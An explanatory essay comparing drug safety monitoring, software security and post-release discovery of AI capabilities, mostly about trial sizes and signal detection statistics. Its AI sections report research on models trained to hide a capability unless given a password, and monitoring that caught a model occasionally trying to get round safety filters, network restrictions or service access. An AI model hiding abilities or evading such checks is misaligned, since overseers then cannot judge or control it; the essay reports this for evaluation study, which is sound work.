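# What drug safety monitoring and software security teach about finding AI capabilities after release

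## What does it mean to discover something after release?

Post-release discovery happens when people who use a product find effects, faults or abilities in it after its makers have finished testing it. Doctors can notice a side effect of a drug already on sale, an outsider can find a security hole in a published program, and users can draw out a skill that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model didn't know it had. Release here means the point at which outsiders can use the product, which is approval and sale for a drug, publication for software, and public or customer access for an AI model.

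Medicine has a long, well-organised record of such discoveries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, keeps a database of suspected drug harms that goes back to 1969 and held about 13 million reports by 2017 (Nevo, 2017, *FDA Post-Marketing Drug Safety Surveillance*). The software industry has its own practices for reporting and fixing problems. AI models became widely used by the public only in the 2020s, and people who worry about what testers miss in them often borrow ideas from these two older fields.

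### How each product reaches its users

A drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, then three phases of trials in people. FDA's public guide to those trials, *Step 3*, gives typical sizes. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to learn how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3, so only six or seven in every hundred that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. FDA reviewers then examine the data and approve or reject the drug. After approval, doctors prescribe it to patients who may be older or sicker than anyone in the trials, and sometimes for purposes the approval does not cover (off-label use).

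FDA is changing the evidence it asks for at approval. Its long-standing default was two well-controlled trials. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and the head of its biologics centre announced a new default of one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or data from a related disease (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the change (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). FDA then issued draft guidance, which the law firm Arnold & Porter interprets as widening the circumstances in which one trial suffices (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The change concerns proof that a drug works, but it also matters for safety because,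 unless the single trial is larger than each of the two it replaces, fewer people will have taken the drug under observation before it goes on sale.

Software goes through a shorter process before release. Programmers write the code, colleagues read the changes, and automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many firms also give an early version to volunteers. Most programs don't need approval from a public authority, and their makers keep sending out updates after release, including patches that repair single defects. Testers cannot try every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. Any untried input may expose a vulnerability, a defect that someone could use to break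 the system's security.

Developers first train the AI models behind chatbots on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They then train the models to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and test the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests of several snapshots (versions saved at different points in training) and of a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran others. The methods in Anthropic's risk assessments include automated question sets, experts who try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red teaming), and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance at a task. For models that do not advance the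 frontier, the company may skip the most laborious methods, including uplift trials, because it considers them unlikely to change its assessment.

### Why an AI test shows only what its elicitation brought out

A capability is something an AI model can do when it is suitably prompted, equipped and run. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, settings and effort a tester uses to get the model to show a capability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts. They connect it to a command line or the internet, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or place it in an agent scaffold, a surrounding program that lets it work in repeated steps. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training computation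 five- to twentyfold would have.

A capability is latent if the model already has it but nobody has yet got the model to show it. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, describes language models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt included a password. A tester without the password would conclude that such a model could not do the task, even after a thousand more attempts. These models were made for the experiment, but the paper also points to many cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of existing models, sometimes long after release.

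A test of a raw model, before its developer has trained it to follow instructions, can miss most of what the finished model can do. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, computer administration and question answering. The raw model solved 5% of them inside a simple agent program, and the June 2023 version, which had been trained to follow instructions, solved 30% in the same program. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and lacked full access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it expected "substantial headroom to remain". Two widely used open-source agent programs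 did worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a tester can also underrate a model by choosing a poor agent program.

Let *s*(*e*) be the model's true success rate under elicitation method *e*. A tester who tries a set of methods *T* learns, apart from chance error, the largest *s*(*e*) among the methods in *T*. Adding methods to *T* can raise that maximum but never lower it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound on capability, and that developers should publish the bound with the conditions under which they obtained it. The bound holds only if the test measures what it is meant to measure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many benchmarks do not.

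Few published test results include those conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited the research literature on language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Without such details, they write, a statement about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They also show how small shortfalls compound. If nine separate choices each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses are independent, the model keeps about 63% of its performance (0.95⁹). They warn that this calculation is only illustrative because real settings interact. Developers' own safety policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer with naming prompt engineering, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) and tool use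 as its elicitation methods, but finds no evidence that these would match what a determined attacker could do.

### Three kinds of late find

Suppose a family buys a baby monitor. After a month, the casing overheats and burns someone's hand, which is a harm. A neighbour finds that his own receiver picks up sound from the nursery, which is a security flaw. The parents find that the monitor lets them hear the doorbell from the garden, which is a useful ability that the manual does not mention.

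People who find drug harms and software flaws have different motives and different proof. Patients experience drug harms without looking for them, and it is often unclear whether the drug was the cause, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Nevo gives the example of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. In May 2016, long after it went on sale, the FDA issued a warning about impulse-control problems. The link became persuasive only when reviewers had a collection of cases, 167 from the agency's database and 17 from the medical literature. In all of them, the problem began after the patient started taking the drug and eased when the patient stopped.

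People usually find security flaws by looking for them, and they can often prove a flaw exists by repeating the attack. They may also have reason to keep it secret, since they could sell or exploit it. In AI systems, "flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability" and covers behaviour or conditions that allow a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed.

A few clear successes prove that a model has a useful ability, but even after any number of failures, a better method might still reveal one. Whoever finds the ability benefits from using it and has little reason to tell the developer. Some developers release models partly to hear about such uses. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* presents that model as a research preview, and the company wrote that it was still exploring what the model could do. The categories also overlap. Finding vulnerabilities in source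 code helps both defenders and intruders. Anthropic allows it in Opus 5 but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers use it more.

### Three reasons why testers miss something

Some properties are too rare to be likely to appear in the trials run before release. If one person in two thousand is allergic to an ingredient in a new sauce, serving it to thirty guests has about a 1.5% chance of revealing the allergy. When no one in a trial shows an effect, the rule of three estimates how common that effect could still be. AI models also have rare behaviours. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a thousand test runs would show no cases about nine times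 in ten.

Other properties arise only in conditions that nobody tested, so more testing under the same conditions would not reveal them. Nevo notes that very young and very old people are usually absent from drug trials, as are many patients with failing kidneys or livers, and that a trial may last weeks or months when patients will take the drug for years. For software and AI models, the untested conditions are unusual inputs. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites this case among failures that users found late.

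Sometimes a property goes undiscovered because nobody has yet thought of the method that reveals it. A cook who has always peeled garlic with a knife learns one day that shaking the cloves hard in a closed jar removes their skins. This would always have worked, but no amount of practice with the knife would have shown it. In AI, the new method can be a way of prompting, such as asking a model to reason step by step. Checklists of known risks help less here because they record what people have already seen. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) provide a long checklist for AI in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* and warn that it is not exhaustive.

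A developer needs more trials to find rare events, different trials to cover untested conditions, and people with other ideas to find unknown methods. Release supplies all of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one led to a discovery. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once said that a company has to "deploy it to a million people before you discover some of the things" a model can do. Those people might matter because there are so many of them, because their circumstances vary, or because they are ingenious. Only in the first case would a developer get the same result by running its existing tests a million times. A tester who finds nothing also can't tell why. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no harmful reactions, the drug might be harmless, it might cause a very rare reaction, or it might cause a common reaction in a group that the trial left out.

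### What corresponds to what

| | Drug | Software | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A substance in a stated dose | Code, which changes with each update | A trained model, with the prompts and tools around it |
| Tester before release | The company that runs the trials; a regulator checks the data | The maker's engineers, sometimes volunteers | The developer's staff and some outside experts |
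| User | Patients and the doctors who prescribe | People and firms that run the program | The public, and firms that build products on the model |
| Report | A spontaneous report: a voluntary notice of a suspected reaction that a clinician or patient sends to the company or the regulator | A bug or vulnerability report to the maker | A message to the developer, a research paper or a public post |
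| Remedy | A new warning, restricted use or withdrawal from sale | A patch | Retraining, filters or narrower access |

The table is a hypothesis to test against the records of the three fields, and some rows already look doubtful. A tablet is the same in the trial and in the patient's home, but an AI model's abilities grow with the tools that users attach to it, even if the model itself does not change. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to a carpenter, who can do more with a better toolbox. In the last row, a developer can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

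A lesson from drug safety or software security applies to AI only where the mechanism behind it is also present. Larger drug trials catch rarer effects because each additional patient is another chance for the effect to occur. Each run of an AI model that chooses its words partly at random is also another chance for a fault to appear, so more runs catch rarer faults when those faults occur at random. More runs don't help with the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*, because every run without the password has the same result.

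Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers might hold back the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities until they can deploy it safely, much as security researchers hold back news of a vulnerability until the affected company has had time to release a patch. Secrecy works in software because it is short and ends with a patch, and once users install it, the published flaw does little damage. Delay also gives defenders time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability. But that capability is often the same skill that makes the model useful, and there may be no patch that removes the danger and keeps the usefulness. In that case, the software precedent doesn't show when developers should stop waiting.

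## Why do drug trials miss effects that appear later?

Companies plan drug trials mainly to show that a treatment works, and they enrol as many patients as they need to show it. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) point out in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* that trials also rarely run longer than this requires. Such trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. How many they miss depends partly on the number of patients, whose effect can be calculated exactly, and partly on who the patients were and how they took the drug, which no formula covers.

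### What a trial with no cases rules out

Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one patient escapes harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the smaller this chance becomes. The rule of three finds the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so −*np* ≈ −3 and therefore

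*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. Even with 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending only on how many patients each series included. Each limit is the largest risk that the data leave plausible, and the true risk may be far lower.

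If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular harm, its risk could still be 1 in 1,000. The formula also gives the chance that a trial of this size will show a harm at least once.

| True risk | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 patients | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in the trial, but it will affect about 100 of the first million users. A trial would need 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm once, and a single case would rarely prove that the drug caused it.

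Most companies test a new drug on fewer than 3,000 people. Duijnhoven and colleagues counted the people who had taken each of 200 medicines before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for ordinary medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, repeated the count for 498 medicines approved from 2011 to 2023 and found medians of 1,787 and 333. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 1,787 people had could still affect up to about 1 in 600 people, and one that none of 333 had could affect up to about 1 in 110. The median for all medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017, probably partly because more of the new medicines were for rare diseases. These totals include healthy volunteers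 and everyone who took even one dose, so fewer people took the drug as a patient would. If the FDA's new default of a single main trial halves the number of people who take a drug before approval, it will double the highest risk that could remain when no cases appear.

In both studies, medicines that were later withdrawn had typically been tested on more people than those still on sale (medians of 2,161 against 1,694 in the older study and 1,710 against 947 in the newer one), though the differences could be due to chance. Companies test drugs for common long-term diseases on more people, and more people then take them, which gives harms more opportunities to appear. The newer study counted withdrawals for any reason, including commercial ones.

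The rule of three uses only the number of patients. Two drugs that each had no cases of liver damage in 1,000 patients get the same limit, even if one is chemically very similar to a drug that damages the liver. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, recommends including such knowledge in the calculation as a prior probability. It concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and warns that a deliberately cautious limit may backfire when used in later calculations.

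When FDA approved the multiple sclerosis drug ocrelizumab in 2017, its label already mentioned progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Nobody in the ocrelizumab trials had developed the infection, but patients on related drugs had. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender et al., 2021) traces the concern to natalizumab, an antibody drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease. In 2006, FDA gave natalizumab a boxed warning about the infection, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label.

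### Harms that look like ordinary illness

The rule of three works best for an illness that almost nobody gets without the drug. But many drug harms are increases in illnesses that are already common, such as heart attacks. Researchers can only detect an increase above the background rate (how often the illness occurs without the drug) by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

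Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack during a trial without the drug and 2% have one with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. They also use a 5% significance level, so that chance alone would produce a positive result in only one trial in twenty. With *p*₁ as the background rate and *p*₂ as the rate on the drug, the approximate number of patients in each arm is

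*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

A trial needs about 2,300 patients in each arm, or 4,600 in all, to detect a rise in the risk of a side effect from 1% to 2% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level. The number per arm is 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)², where 7.85 corresponds to that power and significance level. If the side effect never occurred without the drug and affected 1 in 100 patients who took it, about 300 patients on the drug would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

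If a drug doubled the risk of heart attack from 1% to 2%, a trial of 3,000 patients, split equally between drug and placebo, would have only about a 62% chance of detecting the increase. Among a million users, the drug would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks, a hundred times as many cases as a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

The rarer an effect is without the drug, the more patients a trial needs to detect an increase. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 takes 23,511 patients in each arm, and a doubling from 1 in 5,000 takes 117,697. Large increases are much easier to detect, and a tenfold rise from 1 in 1,000 takes only 1,059 patients in each arm.

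The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a real example. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled the results of many trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a background rate of about 36 in 10,000 patients. Their analysis contributed to the FDA's decision to restrict the drug and led the European regulator to suspend its sale. A single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each arm to test for an increase of that size, so no trial of ordinary size could have settled the question before approval, whether or not the estimate was right.

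Regulators approve some cancer drugs based on trials with no comparison group. Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, report that uses approved this way were more likely to need later label changes for common adverse effects. This makes sense because when every patient in a trial is seriously ill and taking the drug, doctors cannot easily tell which symptoms come from the disease.

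### What more patients would not reveal

Both calculations assume that trial patients face the same risk as later users. If 5% of a drug's future users have failing kidneys, and the drug harms one in ten of them and nobody else, a million users will include 5,000 cases. A trial that excludes people with failing kidneys will show none, whether it enrols 3,000 patients or 300,000.

Companies often narrow the trial population further with a run-in period, in which everyone takes the drug or a placebo for a few weeks and the researchers can then drop those who tolerate it badly or skip doses. Those who remain are the least likely to have trouble. In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) lists run-in periods and the similarity of trial patients among the reasons doctors know little about a drug's safety when it is approved. Patients also select themselves. According to Hammad, Davis and Afsar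 (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, volunteers may be unusually careful about their health, or unusually ill because other treatments have failed. Randomly allocating these volunteers makes the two arms of a trial similar, but it does not make the volunteers representative of the patients who will later take the drug.

Trials are also too short to catch some late effects. An international guideline from the 1990s, ICH E1, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of diseases that do not threaten life. It recommends testing them on at least 1,000 people, with 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people suffers a particular harm, its yearly risk could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. A harm that begins only in the second year of treatment would not appear. The guideline does not explain how these thresholds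 were chosen. Duijnhoven and colleagues want 1,000 to 1,500 people to take such drugs long term before approval.

Many drugs have not met even the existing minimum of one-year data on at least 100 people. Bouwman and colleagues found that 113 of 154 ordinary medicines for long-term use met it, compared with 7 of 101 orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Some of the shortfall is due to figures missing from the European regulator's public reports, and some orphan drugs treat life-threatening diseases, which the guideline does not cover.

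Researchers sometimes publish results from the same cancer trial patients again years later, which makes it possible to measure what short follow-up misses. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, compared early and later results on severe adverse events from 99 randomised trials. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after a patient takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. For each trial, they divided the odds of a severe event on the new treatment by the odds on the comparison treatment. This ratio rose by about 10% on average between the data used for approval and the latest update, with increases in 78 of 103 comparisons.

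That increase is modest, and its cause is uncertain. The researchers found no statistically significant change in events that trial doctors had attributed to the treatment, or in serious adverse events. Patients who stay longer on the new drug have more time to fall ill for any reason. The sample may not be typical either, since 230 of the 329 eligible trials had no later publication to compare.

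Some harms take much longer to recognise than any trial lasts. In Lexchin's records of Canadian drugs, salmon calcitonin, a synthetic hormone, left the market more than 21 years after its approval because of a cancer risk.

Other medicines can change a drug's effects. Hammad and colleagues explain that the body breaks down many drugs with the same enzymes. A drug that blocks an enzyme can make another build up to toxic levels, while one that speeds the enzyme up may stop the other from working, as can happen with hormonal contraceptives. Even a large trial provides little information about any one combination. Suppose 1% of 3,000 trial patients also take a particular heart drug. If none of those 30 people came to harm, the risk could still be nearly 10%.

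Trials can also miss harms from off-label use, because companies test only a few doses, usually for one disease. Even an approved dose can act like a larger one in a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. If a doctor gives a child a drug tested only in adults, the rule of three sets no limit on the risk, because the trials included no children. Studies of late warnings can overlook such harms too. Lexchin, for example, left out safety warnings about misuse, including unapproved uses.

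### How often new risks surface

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied all 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and safety communications (FDA's public alerts) until February 2017. They found at least one such event for 71 of the drugs (32%), and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Of the 123 events, 3 were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications.

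*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs. Accelerated approval lets FDA rely on an early indirect measure of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, while the company continues its studies. Lexchin counted only drugs that left the Canadian market.

| Study | Drugs | Events counted | Drugs affected | Median time to first event |
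|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new US drugs, approved 2001–2010 | Safety withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 32% | 4.2 years |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same events, plus ordinary label warnings | 69% | 2.2 years |
| Lexchin | 528 new Canadian drugs, approved 1990–2009 | Withdrawals | 4.2% | 3.5 years |

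The gap between 32% and 69% comes largely from which events each team counted. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 33 received new ordinary warnings, 6 received new boxed warnings, 4 had safety communications and 2 left the market for safety reasons. Without ordinary warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would have had an event. Fricker, a reporter for the medical news site ecancer, gives a similar figure, 21.4%, for the cancer and blood-disease drugs in the cohort that Downing and colleagues followed. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports a similar pattern among 214 US drugs for rare diseases. About 69% had some safety-related label change, but only 3.7% gained a new boxed warning, and none left the market for safety reasons.

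A new boxed warning may concern a known risk. Hagan and colleagues found that FDA had added 19 boxed warnings after approval to the 83 antibody drugs on the US market in March 2020. For 14 of them, an earlier label already had an ordinary warning about the same risk. The drugs received 3.4 boxed warnings per 100 years of combined time on the market, but only 0.9 for risks with no previous warning. Counts of regulatory action therefore mix newly discovered harms with stronger wording about known ones. Stronger wording can still reflect a discovery, for example that a harm is more common or more often fatal than doctors had thought.

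The counts also depend on how actively people look for harms. Among the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 12 of 13 had a later safety action when the follow-up studies FDA required for accelerated approval included safety analyses, compared with 24 of 39 when they did not. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may help find harms. But FDA may also have asked for safety analyses where it already suspected a problem, in which case differences between the drugs would explain part of the gap.

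Joseph Ross, a co-author of the study of 222 drugs, discussed its results in an interview quoted in The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. He took the safety communications as a sign that the FDA was following new drugs well after approval. Drugs with accelerated approval had about 2.2 times the event rate of other drugs, which he saw as a possible danger of hurried evaluation. Both readings could be right, but a regulator cannot tell from the count alone whether a high figure means unsafe drugs or careful monitoring.

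The evidence on whether faster review leads to more safety problems is also mixed. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline had nearly twice the rate of safety events of other drugs, but those it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs in which those approved through faster routes averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the rest.

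Drugs also gain safety warnings over time. Hagan and colleagues found no antibody that had been on sale for more than eight years without gaining a new warning. A recently approved drug with no warnings may be safer than an older drug, or it may have had fewer users and less time for problems to appear.

Withdrawals are harder to confuse with changes of wording, but they are rare, so trends are hard to see. The share of new Canadian drugs that later left the market stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% across four five-year periods. Lexchin suggests that one explanation is that testing and monitoring stayed equally strict. He also notes that reports of adverse drug reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If monitoring improved while withdrawals stayed level, checks before approval may have become weaker.

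We can't tell from his figures which explanation is right, because Canada approved too few drugs. Detecting a doubling of the withdrawal rate from 4% to 8% between two periods with 80% power would require about 550 new drugs in each, and Canada approved between 114 and 166 per period. Real changes in drug safety could therefore go unnoticed for the same reason that harms go unnoticed in trials, which is that the samples are too small.

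A count of drugs also leaves out the number of people harmed. Half of the 22 drugs withdrawn from the Canadian market had carried no serious safety warning beforehand. Lexchin could find no public figures on how many patients had taken them. Rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of heart problems, had been Canada's tenth most prescribed medicine the year before.

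## How do regulators find a drug's rare effects, and how well does it work?

Once a drug is on sale, patients and their doctors are most likely to notice a harm that its trials missed. Until the 1960s, doctors in most countries had no national office to report it to. Thalidomide, sold from the late 1950s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, damaged the limbs of thousands of unborn babies before the companies selling it withdrew it in 1961. The UK responded by setting up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, according to *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a set of slides from the UK's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The World Health Organization (WHO) followed in 1968 with a programme through which countries share case reports, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report by CIOMS,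 an international council of medical bodies. This work is now a profession, pharmacovigilance, which covers detecting, assessing and preventing harmful drug effects, mostly after approval.

### From a suspicion to a new warning

Suppose a patient's liver begins to fail three weeks after she starts a new tablet. Her family doctor can report this to the UK's drug regulator, the MHRA, even if he can't tell whether the tablet is to blame. *The Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA's guidance for reporters, requires only a suspicion. He can send a report through a website, an app or his patient-records software, and the patient can send one herself. For established drugs, the MHRA asks for all serious suspected reactions, even familiar ones. For new drugs under additional monitoring, which carry a black triangle on their leaflets, it asks for every suspected reaction, however mild.

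In the United States, companies must prepare a spontaneous report whenever they learn of a case with an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). Reports are far more useful when they include dates, doses, and the patient's other illnesses and medicines, but many lack these details. Ball and Dal Pan, who work at the FDA, write that the agency's drug database receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public.

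The report then enters a national database. The MHRA assessed over 101,000 reports of adverse drug reactions in 2024–25. The US database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), held 26.3 million reports at the end of 2025, about twice as many as in 2017. In March 2026 the FDA moved FAERS into a new system that will replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The agency plans to publish reports there as they arrive, instead of quarterly, as before.

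National centres also pass reports on to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs. More than 160 countries belong to the WHO programme. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase. Pooling matters most for rare reactions, because three cases in one country may look like coincidence until they are combined with three from each of nineteen others. It also creates duplicates. The paper found about 11 million reports that appeared in both VigiBase and FAERS, after removing repeated entries within each database.

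Staff at the regulator next look for signals. A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and an effect, strong enough to investigate but not proof. MHRA staff read each week's fatal and serious reports the following week and use statistical software to sort the rest. If the software or a staff member flags the Leeds patient's liver failure, specialists meet to decide whether to investigate it further.

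Assessors then judge whether the drug probably caused the illness. They check that the illness began after the patient took the drug, look for another disease or medicine that could explain it, and compare similar cases against an agreed description of the illness. Ball and Dal Pan write that this assessment still depends mainly on expert judgement. Some reports contain too little information for anyone to judge.

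Most of this happens out of public view, but a 2007 law requires the FDA to post a list of potential signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that it carries the risk. After evaluating a signal, the FDA may do nothing, require a label change, impose a programme to control the risk, ask for more data, or suspend or end sales, though it rarely withdraws a drug.

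### How a computer picks out a signal

Regulators receive too many reports to study each one closely, so they use disproportionality analysis to choose which drugs and events to investigate. This method compares the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event with the share for all other drugs.

| | Reports naming the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
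| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is one share divided by the other:

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 4

The event appears four times as often among drug A's reports as among the rest. Some of that difference could be due to chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 2.6 to 6.2. Panajotovikj and Mestres flag a drug and an event when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and at least five reports list both. Drug A meets both conditions. If only 2 of 100 reports had listed the event, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 1 to 16, and the drug and event would not be flagged because two reports are fewer than the minimum of five.

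The MHRA used to calculate the PRR and now uses the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), as the FDA does. Calculating the EBGM starts with the number of reports expected if the drug and event were unrelated. In the table, 1,000 of the 101,000 reports concern drug A and 520 name the event, so about 5 reports (1,000 × 520 / 101,000) would name both by chance. The actual number is 20, which is 3.9 times as many. This ratio is slightly below the PRR because the comparison now includes drug A's own reports.

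The EBGM then adjusts the ratio towards 1, most strongly when the expected number is small. A single report when the expected number is 0.05 gives a ratio of 20, which would put a single coincidence at the top of the list without this adjustment. For established drugs, the MHRA flags serious events with at least three reports and an EBGM of 2.5 or more, subject to a check on the uncertainty. Filters of this kind remove about 85% of drug–event pairs. Staff still examine reports of deaths, reactions in children and certain alarming conditions regardless of the ratio, and for black-triangle drugs they use the EBGM only for reference.

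### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 4 does not mean that people who take drug A are four times as likely to have the event. Calculating a risk requires knowing how many people took the drug, and a reporting database does not contain that number. The 20 reports could come from 10,000 users or from ten million, and the PRR would be 4 in both cases. The FDA therefore warns against using its reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

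The ratio measures only the mix of illnesses in a drug's reports. If a drug made every kind of illness ten times as common, and people reported them all equally, each illness would keep its usual share of the reports and every PRR would be close to 1. The ratio can also be high because of who takes the drug. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than most other patients, so a harmless diabetes drug might show a high PRR for heart attacks.

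Reporting habits also change. An archived page, FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting System*, lists publicity and the time a drug has been on sale among the factors that influence whether anyone sends a report. The next table changes only the reports in the example and keeps drug A's true risk the same.

| What happens | Drug A: event / all reports | Other drugs: event / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
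| Nothing | 20 / 1,000 | 500 / 100,000 | 4.0 |
| News coverage brings 20 more reports of the event on drug A | 40 / 1,020 | 500 / 100,000 | 7.8 |
| A scandal brings 2,000 reports of the event on drug B | 20 / 1,000 | 2,500 / 102,000 | 0.8 |
| Users send 4,000 reports of nausea on drug A | 20 / 5,000 | 500 / 100,000 | 0.8 |

In the last two rows, large numbers of other reports hide the signal, which statisticians call masking. The MHRA faced an extreme case in 2021, when it received about 425,000 reports on COVID-19 vaccines, compared with about 40,000 reports in total in an ordinary year before the pandemic. It calculates ratios for vaccines separately, partly because reports of sore arms and fevers would otherwise dominate the comparison. Reports on other medicines also rose during the pandemic, which the MHRA put down to greater public awareness of the scheme.

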